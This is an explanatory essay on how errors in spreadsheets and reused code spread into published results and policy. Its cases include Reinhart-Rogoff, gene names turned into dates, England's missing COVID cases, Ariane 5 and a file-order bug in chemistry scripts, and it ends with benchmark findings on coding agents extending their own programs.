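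## How do spreadsheet errors reach published results and policy?

The fault in AFNI reached many studies, but one repair fixed it for everyone who upgraded. Most spreadsheets have a single author and nobody else reads their formulas, so each one needs its own check. Spreadsheets are also layered code, because a formula in one cell uses the results of other cells, which may use others in turn, and the total at the bottom depends on them all. *Reducing Errors in Excel Models with Component-Based Software Engineering* (Hatmaker, 2023) repeats Microsoft's description of Excel as the world's most widely used programming language. Since 2022, Excel users have been able to turn a formula into a function that other spreadsheets can reuse.

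### The chance that at least one cell is wrong

Suppose a total depends on n cells, and each has the same chance e of containing a mistake, independently of the others. One cell is right with probability 1 − e, and all n are right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The chance that at least one is wrong is therefore

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1% and n is 100, this comes to 63%. Measured error rates are often higher than 1%. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that 967 people who built spreadsheets alone in 14 laboratory studies made mistakes in 3.9% of cells on average. Close inspections of three spreadsheets in actual use found rates of 1.2%, 2.2% and 2.5%.

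| Error rate per cell | 25 cells | 100 cells | 1,000 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3.9% | 63% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Panko calls this error compounding, using the word in yet another sense. The chance of a mistake rises with the number of cells, but the formula doesn't imply that any mistake gets bigger. The formula also applies to a program that calls n routines, whoever wrote them, though e has to be measured on that kind of code.

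The prediction looks about right for large spreadsheets. In the audits that Panko combined, 94% of 85 working spreadsheets contained errors. In *Correctness is not enough*, Pryor (2008) applied the formula with a 1% error rate to six spreadsheets from real reviews and got an 81% to 97% chance of containing an error for five of them. He found these predictions hard to test because most spreadsheets have no specification of what they should calculate. He also warns that the samples in such audits may be biased, for instance towards spreadsheets that people already suspect.

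The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but people fill spreadsheets by copying. One of Pryor's spreadsheets had 144,378 formula cells but only 284 different formulas. If the original is wrong, so are its copies. In an audit of 50 spreadsheets in *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009), a single mistake affected about ten cells on average. Suppose 100 cells consist of ten blocks of ten copies, and each block is either entirely right or entirely wrong. An error rate of 1% then gives a 10% chance of a wrong total, rather than the 63% given by the formula. It therefore matters whether a researcher counts mistakes or affected cells. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) describes a rule that counts each mistake once, in the cell where it occurred.

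Review also lowers the risk, but it misses many errors. In nine experiments, people inspecting spreadsheets found 60% of the errors on average. Removing that share would cut an error rate of 3.9% to about 1.6%, which still leaves a 79% chance of at least one error in 100 cells. Building the spreadsheet in a group may help more. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) summarizes an experiment in which students working alone had an error rate of 5.6%, compared with 3.8% for pairs and 1.9% for groups of four. Even so, 64% of the spreadsheets from groups of four contained an error.

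The most important omission is the size of the errors. In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Lawson and Baker (2007) audited 25 working spreadsheets, asked the developers to confirm each suspected error, and then corrected it to see how much the result changed. They confirmed 117 errors in 16 of the spreadsheets and none in the other nine. Of these errors, 47 had no effect on any result, often because a formula pointed to the wrong cell but that cell happened to contain the right number. In Voas's terms there was no infection, but there would be as soon as the two cells differed. Some developers already knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" and had kept it because it gave the right answer. Powell and colleagues could calculate a percentage change for 66 of the remaining 70 errors. The change was below 10% for 47 of them and above 100% for four. The largest error in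 money was over $100 million.

### Fifteen countries instead of twenty

In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff grouped the years from 1946 to 2009 in 20 advanced economies by the ratio of public debt to GDP. Average growth was between 2.8% and 4.1% in the three groups with debt below 90% of GDP, and −0.1% in the group above 90%. Politicians who wanted to reduce public debt cited the paper widely. It was the only evidence on debt and growth in Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan, which the US House of Representatives passed.

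Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, could not reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's figures from the data the pair had put online. In April 2013 Reinhart and Rogoff sent them the working spreadsheet. One formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Herndon and colleagues put the correct average growth rate for the high-debt group at 2.2%.

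The missing rows explain only a small part of the difference. The spreadsheet also left out several years just after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. It averaged growth within each country before averaging across countries, so a country with one year of high debt counted as much as one with 19.

New Zealand shows how these two choices combined. Its growth in five years of high debt was 7.7%, 11.9%, −9.9%, 10.8% and −7.6%, an average of 2.6%. The spreadsheet used only the last of these years, and a copying mistake turned −7.6% into −7.9%. Since only seven countries remained in the group, that one bad year counted for a seventh of the final average, as much as Britain's 19 years.

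Correcting the problems one after another gives these averages:

| Calculation | Average growth with debt above 90% of GDP |
|---|---|
| As published | −0.1% |
| Correct the copying mistake | 0.0% |
| Also include the missing rows | 0.3% |
| Also include the missing years | 1.9% |
| Also give every year equal weight | 2.2% |

In this order, the missing rows account for 0.3 of the 2.3 percentage points, and in other orders for between 0.2 and 0.5. Their effect was small partly because they removed only Belgium from the high-debt group. Austria and Denmark never had debt above 90%, and the other omissions had already removed the only high-debt years for Australia and Canada.

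The missing years are a clearer case of an error that grew in a later step. Leaving them out lowers the average only from 2.2% to 1.9% if every year has equal weight, but from 1.9% to 0.3% if every country does. Weighting countries equally did little harm by itself, and it is defensible. Herndon and colleagues concede that successive years in one country may not be independent evidence, so 19 British years may not deserve 19 times the weight of one year in New Zealand.

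In *Reinhart and Rogoff: Responding to Our Critics* (2013), the two economists accepted that the row range was wrong but denied selecting data unfairly or weighting it unconventionally. They said they had always used the median in public, which is less sensitive to extreme values and showed growth about one percentage point lower when debt was high. They also pointed out that their 2012 paper gave average growth of 2.3% for the high-debt group, almost the same as their critics' figure. In *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, Rogoff (2013) accused the critics of misrepresentation and of failing to cite later work.

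Reinhart and Rogoff's corrections show how much the average depended on a few data points. In *Errata* (2013), they kept the equal weighting of countries and got average growth of 0.3% for the high-debt group after including the missing rows. Restoring two of the missing years for New Zealand raised this to 1.0% or 2.0%, depending on the source for that country's GDP. Both sources record a boom followed by a slump in the early 1950s but date it a year apart, so 1951 is a slump in one and a boom of about 14% to 16% in the other. The median for the high-debt group was 1.9% or 2.5%, compared with 2.9% for the group below it, so the claimed one-point difference holds with one source but shrinks to 0.4 points with the other.

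An average of 0.3% would have supported the case for cutting debt almost as well as −0.1%, so a reviewer who caught only the wrong row range would have changed little. Politicians cited the figure, but this does not show that it changed their budgets.

### Genes that turned into dates

Biologists give genes short names, such as SEPT2 for septin 2. When someone opens a list of genes, Excel's default settings convert SEPT2 to 2-Sep and MARCH1 to 1-Mar. An identifier such as 2310009E13 becomes the number 2.31E+13. Researchers first described the problem in 2004.

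*Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) scanned the Excel files attached to papers in 18 journals. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) had at least one converted gene name. *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021) reported a second scan, which found errors in 3,436 of 11,117 papers (30.9%).

The higher figure doesn't show that the problem got worse, because the second scan covered hundreds of journals and also detected gene names that had become five-digit numbers. Spreadsheets store a date as a count of days from the start of 1900, so SEPT2 can become September 2, 2016, and then 42615 if someone changes the cell's format. These numbers appeared in 15.7% of a sample of affected files. Removing that share of the affected papers would lower the rate only to about 26%, so the wider range of journals probably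 mattered too. From 2014 to 2020 the rate stayed between 28% and 33%, with no clear trend.

The fault lasted this long despite being well known, partly because Excel gave no warning when it converted gene names to dates and, as of 2021, had no setting to turn the conversion off. Automatic dates presumably suit most users, few of whom work with genes. A few wrong names are also easy to miss among thousands of rows, and neither journals nor reviewers routinely looked for them, although sorting the column brings them to the top. In the first scan, 13.8% of *BMC Bioinformatics* papers with gene lists still had errors, even though the journal had published the 2004 warning.

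Other spreadsheet programs also changed how they handled gene names. In 2016 Ziemann and colleagues found that LibreOffice converted them and Google Sheets left them alone. By 2021 Abeysooriya and colleagues found that Google Sheets converted them, while LibreOffice no longer did. A laboratory that had moved to Google Sheets to avoid the problem would have had it again without changing anything.

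The committee that names human genes then changed names that spreadsheets read as dates, such as SEPT1 (now SEPTIN1) and MARCH1 (now MARCHF1). This protects files that use the new names, but older datasets still contain the old ones. As of 2021, several other species also had vulnerable gene names. Some human gene names are also vulnerable when the computer is set to another language. Abeysooriya and colleagues found that AGO2 had become a date in August, as it might in Spanish or Italian, and TAMM41 a date in January, apparently from the Finnish *tammikuu*. In *Gene Updater* (2022), Koh, Ooi and colleagues checked files that 11 journals published in June 2022 and found date errors in 28 of the 81 that contained gene names. This share of files isn't directly comparable with the earlier scans, which counted papers, but it shows that renaming had not yet solved the problem.

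Some gene names cannot be recovered from the date alone. MARCH1 and MARC1 are different genes, but both turn into 1-Mar, a collision like those that cause masking. Readers can tell them apart only by using another column, such as a description of the gene. In the first scan, 166 of the 987 affected files had no such information.

Later programs do not make a converted name more wrong, but software that looks up genes by name finds no match for 2-Sep and leaves the gene out. Koh and colleagues point out that an analysis of cell division could lose some of its evidence this way, because several septins help cells divide. The scans counted wrong names but did not test whether these errors changed any paper's conclusions, and some scientists have argued that they seldom would.

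### The missing COVID-19 cases

In autumn 2020, laboratories in England reported positive COVID-19 tests to Public Health England. The agency used the data for the official daily count and passed it to NHS Test and Trace, which asked infected people whom they had met and told those contacts to isolate. One step in this process used XLS, an old Excel format that holds at most 65,536 rows. When the data exceeded that limit, the extra cases were left out. Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* says that 15,841 cases were missing from the daily figures for September 25 to October 2.

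The health secretary told Parliament that the government had decided in July to replace this "legacy system", according to Digital Health. Greg Clark (2020), who chaired the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the head of the tracing service to ask what certification and safeguards the Excel-based system had. Like the Patriot's limit on running time, a file format's row limit is part of its interface contract and causes no trouble until the data exceed it.

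The missing rows made the daily case count too low for about a week. Adding the cases later corrected the count but could not make up for the delay in contact tracing. The infected people had received their test results, but Test and Trace had not promptly reached an estimated 48,000 of their contacts, who had meanwhile spent days meeting other people.

Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, estimated the harm by comparing 315 districts. The government had not published how many cases were missing in each district, so they worked it out from successive versions of the official data. For tests taken from September 20 to 27, they subtracted the cases known on October 2 from those known in mid-November, which gave 7,242 cases that had been reported late. They compared how infections changed in districts with many late cases and in districts with few, allowing for how the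 epidemic had been developing in each. In a stricter version, they matched districts with similar epidemics. Adur and Watford, for example, were closely matched, but Adur had 6.3 late cases per 100,000 people and Watford had 3.4.

Infections, and then deaths, rose more in the districts with more late cases. Depending on the method, Fetzer and Graeber attribute 126,836 to 185,188 extra infections and 1,521 to 2,049 extra deaths to the delay. They advise against taking these estimates at face value, since infections spread between districts and do not grow linearly. The later journal version, *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (2021), describes the evidence as close to that of a randomized trial.

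The top of the range amounts to about 25 extra infections for each late case they identified. *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, a Johns Hopkins review of the working paper, describes the evidence as strong but this number as possibly too high, because each case had only about three contacts to trace. The number may be high partly because the calculation divides by 7,242 cases, although 15,841 were late. If the other late cases were spread across districts in the same way, the figure would be nearer 12.

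Onward spread could account for most of the extra infections. If each infected person infects 1.3 others five days later, one extra infection leads to about 24 in five weeks, counting the first. At that rate, 12 extra infections per late case would require about one extra infection at the start for every two late cases, which is still a lot for a delay of about a week. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a rapid review, found the British evidence on contact tracing inconclusive overall, though 12 of its 13 studies were models. The true toll could be well below the published range, but even a fifth of the lowest estimate would be about 25,000 infections, more than the number of cases missing from the spreadsheet.

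## Does reusing code lower or raise the risk of defects?

A programmer who calls an existing routine writes less code and so has fewer chances to make a mistake, but the new program inherits any fault in the routine. Researchers usually compare new and reused code by defect density, the number of known defects per thousand lines. Reused code nearly always has the lower density, often by a wide margin, as long as programmers leave it mostly unchanged.

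### New and reused code compared

*Measuring the Impact of Reuse on Quality and Productivity in Object-Oriented Systems* (Melo, Briand and Basili, 1995) came closest to an experiment. The researchers randomly divided a graduate class at the University of Maryland into eight teams. Each team spent four months building a system to manage a video shop's customers and rentals. The researchers offered ready-made libraries for windows, text and databases, but let each team decide how much to use. Experienced professionals then tested all eight systems with similar test plans.

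*An Analysis of Errors in a Reuse-Oriented Development Environment* (Thomas, Delis and Basili, 1997) examined the error records of seven simulators that NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center developed in the programming language Ada. Both studies sorted components by how much of the original code the programmers had changed, with 25% as the line between slight and extensive modification.

| Origin of the code | Student systems (errors per 1,000 lines) | NASA simulators (errors per 1,000 statements) |
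|---|---|---|
| New | 6.11 | 13.0 |
| Extensively modified | 4.89 | 14.0 |
| Slightly modified | 1.50 | 7.4 |
| Unchanged | 0.06 | 1.2 |

The two studies measure code in different units, since an Ada statement can run over several lines, but they show a similar pattern. Unchanged code had about a hundredth of the error density of new code in the student systems and about a tenth at NASA. Extensive modification removed most or all of this benefit, and extensively modified code did not differ significantly from new code in either study. Thomas and colleagues suggest that adapting a component is difficult because the programmer has to understand both what it does now and what the new program needs. Design mistakes caused 27% of the errors in slightly modified components, 20% in extensively modified ones, 17% in new ones and 3% in unchanged ones.

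Selby (2005), in *Enabling reuse-based software development of large-scale systems*, found much the same in 2,954 modules from 25 NASA systems. Unchanged modules had 98% fewer faults on average than new ones, and slightly modified modules had 55% fewer, as reported in *Quality, productivity and economic benefits of software reuse* (Mohagheghi and Conradi, 2007), a review of 11 industrial studies. Unchanged modules were smaller, which exaggerates the difference per module, but they also had the fewest faults per line. Selby's systems came from the same NASA environment as the Ada simulators, so the two results are not fully independent.

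Six of the 11 studies in the review measured defect density. All six found it was lower with reuse, and five reported a significant difference. At Hewlett-Packard, for example, reused code in two products had less than a quarter of the defect density of new code.

Defect density can exaggerate the benefit of reuse, as it does for the student systems. The team that reused the most code had 1.03 errors per thousand lines, and the team that reused none had 8.68, about eight times as many. But the first system had 23,354 lines and the second had 5,068, so they contained about 24 and 44 errors, less than twice as many. These counts are the fairer comparison because both systems did the same job. They still show a clear benefit from reuse, since the four teams whose systems were at least 40% reused code had 15 to 26 errors each, and the other four had 33 to 44.

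The density is so low partly because a program that uses one class (a unit of code) from a library must also include every class the first one inherits from. These extra lines count as reused code even if the program never runs most of them. Tests of the video shop program cannot expose faults in code that it never runs.

### Fewer faults, but worse ones

In *An Empirical Study of Software Reuse vs. Defect-Density and Stability*, Mohagheghi, Conradi and colleagues (2004) studied three releases of an Ericsson telecom system that had more than 400,000 lines of code and shared some of its components with a second product. According to the later review, the shared components had 44% to 61% of the fault density of the others. However, 37% of their faults were severe, compared with 27% in the other components.

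Combining the two figures shows that shared components had roughly 60% to 84% as many severe faults per line as the other components (0.44 × 37/27 and 0.61 × 37/27). This difference was smaller than for minor faults, probably because of the shared components' position in the system, where a failure could make the service unavailable or force a restart. Severity ratings are also partly subjective. Mohagheghi and colleagues found fewer defects in the shared components after delivery, which they took as a sign that developers gave priority to fixing them.

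At NASA, errors in code reused without changes were rarer than in new code but harder to correct. About 22% of them took more than a day, compared with 10% in new code. Programmers may have known the older code less well, or earlier projects may have already removed the easy errors. All of these slow-to-correct errors had escaped the tests of individual components. Because errors in unchanged code were so rare, programmers still spent 88% less time on them per thousand statements than on errors in new code.

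### Three reasons for the difference

The most obvious explanation for lower defect density in reused code is that each project can expose faults in a component, which programmers repair before the next project begins. If this were the whole explanation, a component's defect density would fall from one project to the next, however its developers first wrote it. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same components from their first use, but only two of the 11 studies in the review reported data from several releases or years.

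Developers may also take more care over code that others will depend on. Hewlett-Packard spent 11% more on a reusable component than on an ordinary one, and another company in the review spent 60% to 150% more. Researchers could isolate the effect by asking two groups to write the same component and telling only one that other teams would rely on it. They would have to compare the two versions before anyone used either.

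Finally, programmers may choose to reuse code that was already good or simple. The unchanged NASA components that contained working code averaged 24.5 statements, compared with 45.8 for new ones, and depended on about a third as many other units. Selby found that unchanged modules made few calls to the rest of the system and had many comments. Small size does not explain the unchanged components' low defect density, because in the NASA data, small components generally had more defects per statement. But a routine with few connections to other code may be easier to get right, whatever its size.

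Selection for quality may matter less outside large organizations. In *An Empirical Study on the Reuse of Third-Party Libraries in Open-Source Software*, Zaimi, Ampatzoglou and colleagues (2015) found no clear evidence that open-source projects choose libraries based on quality.

To rule out selection, researchers would have to decide at random which components a team reuses and which it rewrites. None of the studies in the review did this. Melo and colleagues assigned students to teams at random, but the teams chose what to reuse. Comparing new and reused code within each team rules out the explanation that better programmers reused more, but the libraries may still have been good because other people had already used them for years.

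One comparison suggests that reusing code is not enough by itself to reduce defects. An Italian company built two accounting products, one with only a general-purpose library and one with an additional library designed for accounting. The product with the accounting library received 44% fewer customer complaints per line of code. Within that product, the parts that reused more code drew fewer complaints, but the product with only the general library showed no such pattern.

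Most of this evidence concerns code that organizations wrote for their own later use. Their programmers could often ask a colleague what a routine was for, which is harder with a package from the internet. Mohagheghi and Conradi also warn that companies probably publish their successes more often than their failures.

### When the setting changes

Leveson and Weiss (2004), in *Making Embedded Software Reuse Practical and Safe*, argue that the benefits of reusing code can disappear when the code moves to a new setting. Software depends on assumptions about the equipment around it that programmers often don't document. A long record of success in the old setting is then little evidence that the code will work in the new one.

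The European rocket Ariane 5 reused navigation software from Ariane 4. On its first flight, on June 4, 1996, the rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after launch. The inquiry board traced the failure to a routine that converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. The programmers had left this conversion unprotected because the number could not exceed that limit on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 followed a different path and gained horizontal speed much faster, so the number exceeded the limit and the navigation unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had already failed for the same reason.

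The routine served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. According to Leveson and Weiss, engineers' fear of modifying reused software contributed to the accident, and poorly structured documentation made the original design decisions hard to review. Leaving code unchanged was the wrong choice here, although it was associated with few errors at NASA.

Changing the code without understanding it can be just as harmful. NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter used software adapted from an earlier spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor. The earlier code converted imperial units to metric inside a longer equation, without a clear comment. When programmers replaced the equation to suit a different thruster, they left out the conversion, and NASA lost the spacecraft. Reused code can also contain a fault that did no harm in the original system. The software error behind the deaths from the Therac-25, a radiation therapy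 machine, was also present in the earlier Therac-20, but separate hardware in that machine prevented overdoses.

These accidents show how reuse can fail, but not how often, because Leveson and Weiss did not compare them with the failures of newly written software. They also view reuse at NASA Goddard less favourably than Thomas and colleagues do. They report that reuse there was about 70% in the next project but soon dwindled, so the organization never recovered the extra cost of making modules reusable. In the seven Ada simulators, by contrast, the share of code reused unchanged rose from 4% in the earliest project to 89% in the latest. But the simulators all did similar work, and when Goddard moved to a substantially different kind of application, unchanged reuse fell to 40% or 50% in Ada and below 10% in Fortran. Both accounts suggest that reuse is most worthwhile when the next program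 closely resembles the last.

Leveson and Weiss recommend reusing the specification, with its assumptions written down, and writing new code from it. They consider the cost of rewriting the code insignificant compared with that of checking old code in a new setting. Coding agents make rewriting even cheaper, but the new code will repeat the old mistake if the specification still omits the same assumption.

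### A script that depended on file order

The setting can change even when people use a program for its original purpose. In 2014 Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye published scripts for calculating chemical shifts, numbers that help chemists work out the structure of a molecule. The University of Hawaiʻi's *UH team finds NMR computation glitch* (2019) describes how a graduate student, Yuheng Luo, tried to verify calculations just before publication and found that the scripts' results depended on the operating system.

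Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts may have affected hundreds of studies* gives the results for one calculation:

| Operating system | Result |
|---|---|
| Windows 10 | 173.2 (correct) |
| macOS Mavericks | 173.2 (correct) |
| macOS Mojave | 172.7 |
| Ubuntu 16 | 172.4 |

A molecule can take several shapes, and the scripts needed two files for each shape, one with its energy and one with its chemical shifts. They listed the files with Python's glob function and matched the two lists by position. But glob returns files in whatever order the operating system supplies. If the two lists were in different orders, the scripts combined the energy of one shape with the shifts of another.

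Suppose a molecule spends 90% of its time in a shape with a shift of 172 and 10% in a shape with a shift of 182. The correct average is 173, but swapping the files gives 181. The errors in the table are much smaller, at most 0.5% of the correct value, so the results would not have looked wrong. Errors that small could still matter, because Chemistry World reports that the molecules in the Hawaiʻi study each had eight possible arrangements that were hard to tell apart.

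Willoughby said the scripts had worked properly when he wrote them because the operating system sorted the files. A Mac user who later upgraded from Mavericks to Mojave could therefore have got a different answer from the same script and the same data. *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors In More Than 100 Published Studies*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, adds that the documentation for glob was ambiguous about the order until 2016. Glob didn't guarantee an order, but the scripts relied on the one their writers saw on their own computers. The fix was to sort the files explicitly.

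The university estimated that the fault could affect more than 100 papers, and Chemistry World put the number at more than 150. The university's figure refers to papers that cite the original article, some of which may not have used the scripts, or may have used them on a system that sorted the files correctly. After the scripts had been in use for five years, nobody knew how many results were wrong, because that depended on which computer each chemist had used.

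### One fault in a hundred programs

Reuse can make the average program more reliable while making a widespread failure more likely. Suppose 100 programs each need a date routine. If 100 programmers write their own, and each routine has an independent 1% chance of containing a serious fault, the expected number of faulty programs is 100 × 0.01 = 1. If all 100 programs share one routine with a 1% chance of a serious fault, the expected number is still 1, but there is a 99% chance that no program is faulty and a 1% chance that all 100 are.

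| Arrangement | Expected number of faulty programs | Chance that none is faulty | Chance that at least 10 are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate routines, each with a 1% risk | 1 | 37% | Less than 1 in 10 million |
| One shared routine with a 1% risk | 1 | 99% | 1% |
| One shared routine with a 0.1% risk | 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

In the last row, sharing has reduced the expected number of faulty programs by 90%, about the same as the reduction in error density at NASA. Yet the chance of ten or more faulty programs is over 10,000 times higher than with separate routines. (The calculation assumes that separate programmers make independent mistakes, which is optimistic.)

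How much this matters depends on whether the programs are supposed to back each other up. Shops that use the same date routine usually aren't. If a fault in the routine would make each of 100 shops lose $1,000, the average total loss is $1,000 in each of the first two rows and $100 in the last, so the shared routine with the lower risk is better. When programs are supposed to back each other up, a joint failure does far more damage than the same number of separate failures. Ariane 5 had two navigation units so that one could take over from the other, but both ran the same software, so the second unit gave no protection against a fault in it.

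Sharing code can also speed up the discovery of a fault. If each of 100 users has an independent 1% chance per month of noticing and reporting it, the chance that at least one will do so within a month is 63%. A single user would take more than eight years on average. Sharing only helps in this way if users can see that something is wrong, and the chemists who ran the scripts on only one computer had no other results to compare with theirs.

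### How far a fault can reach

Modern programs often depend on packages that their developers did not choose directly. In March 2016 a programmer removed left-pad, an 11-line routine that adds characters to the start of a piece of text, from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. Installations of popular tools such as Babel failed because they relied on packages that needed left-pad. People noticed immediately because a missing package stops an installation, but a package that returns a wrong value can pass it to the programs that depend on it without stopping them.

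A list of dependencies shows which packages a fault could reach, but not which ones it will harm. Suppose ten packages call a faulty routine, ten others depend on each of those, and ten more depend on each of these. If none overlap, 1,110 packages depend on the routine directly or indirectly. If each package has a 20% chance of producing wrong results when something it calls directly is wrong, the expected number of affected packages is 2 in the first layer, 4 in the second and 8 in the third, or 14 in all. At 5%, the expected total is less than one.

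How far an error spreads depends on the number of direct dependents per package multiplied by the chance that each passes the error on. If the product is above 1, the number of affected packages grows from layer to layer, and if it is below 1, the number shrinks. The chance can be low because many callers never run the faulty part of the code, just as the JavaScript files in Jahangirova and colleagues' experiment reached only 22 of 132 faults. Counting dependents therefore tends to overstate the damage, but it can also miss some of it, because copied code does not appear in a list of dependencies. The chemistry scripts would also have been missing from such a list if chemists took them from the article instead of installing them as a package.

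The same trade-off applies to security. *Software Reuse Cuts Both Ways*, by Gkortzis, Feitosa and Spinellis, points out that relying on mature packages can make a system more secure, but that each additional package can also give attackers another way in.

### A library written this morning

A library that a coding agent wrote this morning has not been used in earlier projects that could have exposed its faults. Nobody has chosen it over other libraries because of its record, and another agent may call it simply because it is already in the project. All of its code is new in the NASA categories, so there is no reason to expect it to have the error density of unchanged code from an older project.

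Code with no history of use can still get extra care, but someone has to ask for it. A developer can have the agent record its assumptions, test the library on several operating systems and check what happens at the limits of each number format. At Hewlett-Packard, that kind of preparation was part of the work of producing a reusable component. An agent that writes a helper in the middle of another task has no particular reason to prepare it for callers with different needs.

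Reusing the library immediately reduces the new code in each program that calls it, and allows one repair to fix them all. But if the library's routines are as likely to be wrong as the code they replace, sharing them doesn't reduce the expected number of faulty programs, and one fault can affect every program that uses them. The expected number falls once users or testers find faults in the library and somebody repairs them, but it's hard to tell from the older studies how long that takes.

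Intensive testing can replace some of the missing history, since an agent can often run hundreds of tests in minutes. But the tests have to vary the conditions that could expose a fault. On a computer that always lists files in the right order, running the chemistry scripts 300 times would have been no more likely to reveal the fault than running them once.

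## What happens when agents keep extending their own code?

A user may ask an agent to add a feature to a program it wrote only hours earlier, which means building on code that nobody has used for long. Many tests of coding agents don't cover this situation. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, starts every task from code that human developers wrote. In 2026, several research groups tested agents on code that agents had written earlier and found that they usually did worse on it, though the reason is harder to establish.

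### Thirty-six programs in 196 steps

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents write 36 programs from scratch and then extend them in steps called checkpoints. Each program has three to eight checkpoints, 196 in all. One program searches source code. At first it only has to find exact text and simple patterns in Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, patterns based on the structure of the code, automatic fixes, and three more languages. An agent that writes assumptions about Python into every function at the first checkpoint has a lot to rewrite at the second.

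Each checkpoint starts a new session. The agent sees the new specification and the existing code, but not the earlier conversation or the tests. The specification describes only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal design.

A checkpoint counts as fully solved only if the program passes every test, including the tests from all earlier checkpoints. Orlanski and colleagues also report two easier scores. The isolated score leaves out the earlier tests, and the core score includes only tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows directly. The models in the study are no longer the strongest. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the research, publishes results for newer models on its *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard.

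| Score | Best in the study | Best on the leaderboard, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 14.8% (GPT-5.5) | 16.3% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Isolated | 28.1% (GPT-5.5) | 32.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Core | 67.3% (Opus 4.6) | 74.0% (Opus 5.5) |

(The study's text attributes the 67.3% to Opus 4.5, but its table gives that model 57.7%.)

None of the 15 models in the study completed any of the 36 programs without failing at least one test. GPT-5.5's score of 14.8% means it passed 29 checkpoints, spread over 18 programs. The standard is strict because a single failed test fails the checkpoint, and the core scores show that the programs often did most of what the specification required. Still, newer models have raised the best full score only from 29 checkpoints to 32. The leaderboard does not yet include GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2, and it doesn't report whether any newer model has completed a whole program.

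### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code itself changed. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. To calculate it, they first find each function's cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of decisions in it (such as if-statements and loops) plus one. They then give each function a "mass":

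mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total mass of all functions that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one large function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, and five small functions, each with 25 lines and a complexity of 4. The agent can add the next feature by writing two more small functions or by extending the large one, which then grows to 144 lines and a complexity of 30.

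| Program | Mass of the large function | Mass of the small functions | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new feature | 200 | 100 | 0.67 |
| Feature added to the large function | 360 | 100 | 0.78 |
| Feature added as two small functions | 200 | 140 | 0.59 |

Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate the structure of other code in the program or match one of 137 patterns the researchers consider wasteful, such as storing a value in a variable and using it only once. Neither measure depends on whether the program gives correct results.

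Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program, Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity from 13 to 92. The function first used a standard Python module to read the user's options, but by the end it used a hand-written loop with two nearly identical branches for each of seven options. Anyone who later changes how the program reads options has to edit all 14 branches, and may miss one. In a blog post on an earlier version of the benchmark, Orlanski reported that Opus 4.6 tended to copy and paste, while GPT-5.3 Codex added too many layers of abstraction.

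For comparison, the researchers measured 473 Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits (saved changes) from the history of each.

| | Agents' programs | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |
| Verbosity rose over time | 75.5% | 68% |

Verbosity rose almost as often in the human repositories, though by less. In the study, the agents' increase per step was five times the human increase for erosion and more than six times for verbosity. But each agent step was a checkpoint that added a substantial feature to a small new program, whereas each human step was a commit, which may change only a few lines of a project that has existed for years. The list of wasteful patterns may also make human code look better by comparison, because the researchers compiled it partly from code that agents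 had written.

Newer models don't all write the same kind of code either. On the leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra at a high effort setting has an average verbosity of 0.16, below the human average. This comparison assumes that Snorkel scored it with the same patterns as the older models, which is uncertain because Snorkel's page lists many more patterns than the study does. Astra's erosion is 0.56, well above the human figure, and GPT-6 Sol's is at least 0.75, as high as most older models' erosion.

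One set of instructions told the agent to avoid oversized functions, needless checks and other common style faults. With GPT-5.5, it lowered average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and average verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but the full score also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across three models, the instructions reduced erosion by 34% to 57%, more than the "up to a third" reported in the study's abstract. The code generally started out cleaner and then declined at about the same rate as without the instructions, except with GPT-5.4, whose code improved over the course of a program.

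### Harder tasks or worse code?

The full score would fall at later checkpoints even if the inherited code did no harm to new work, so the fall can't show that agents failed because their code had decayed. The probabilities multiply as they do for the cells of a spreadsheet. If an agent has an 80% chance of getting each checkpoint right and never repairs an old mistake, the chance that its program passes every test falls to 33% by the fifth checkpoint, although the agent is just as good at the fifth task as at the first.

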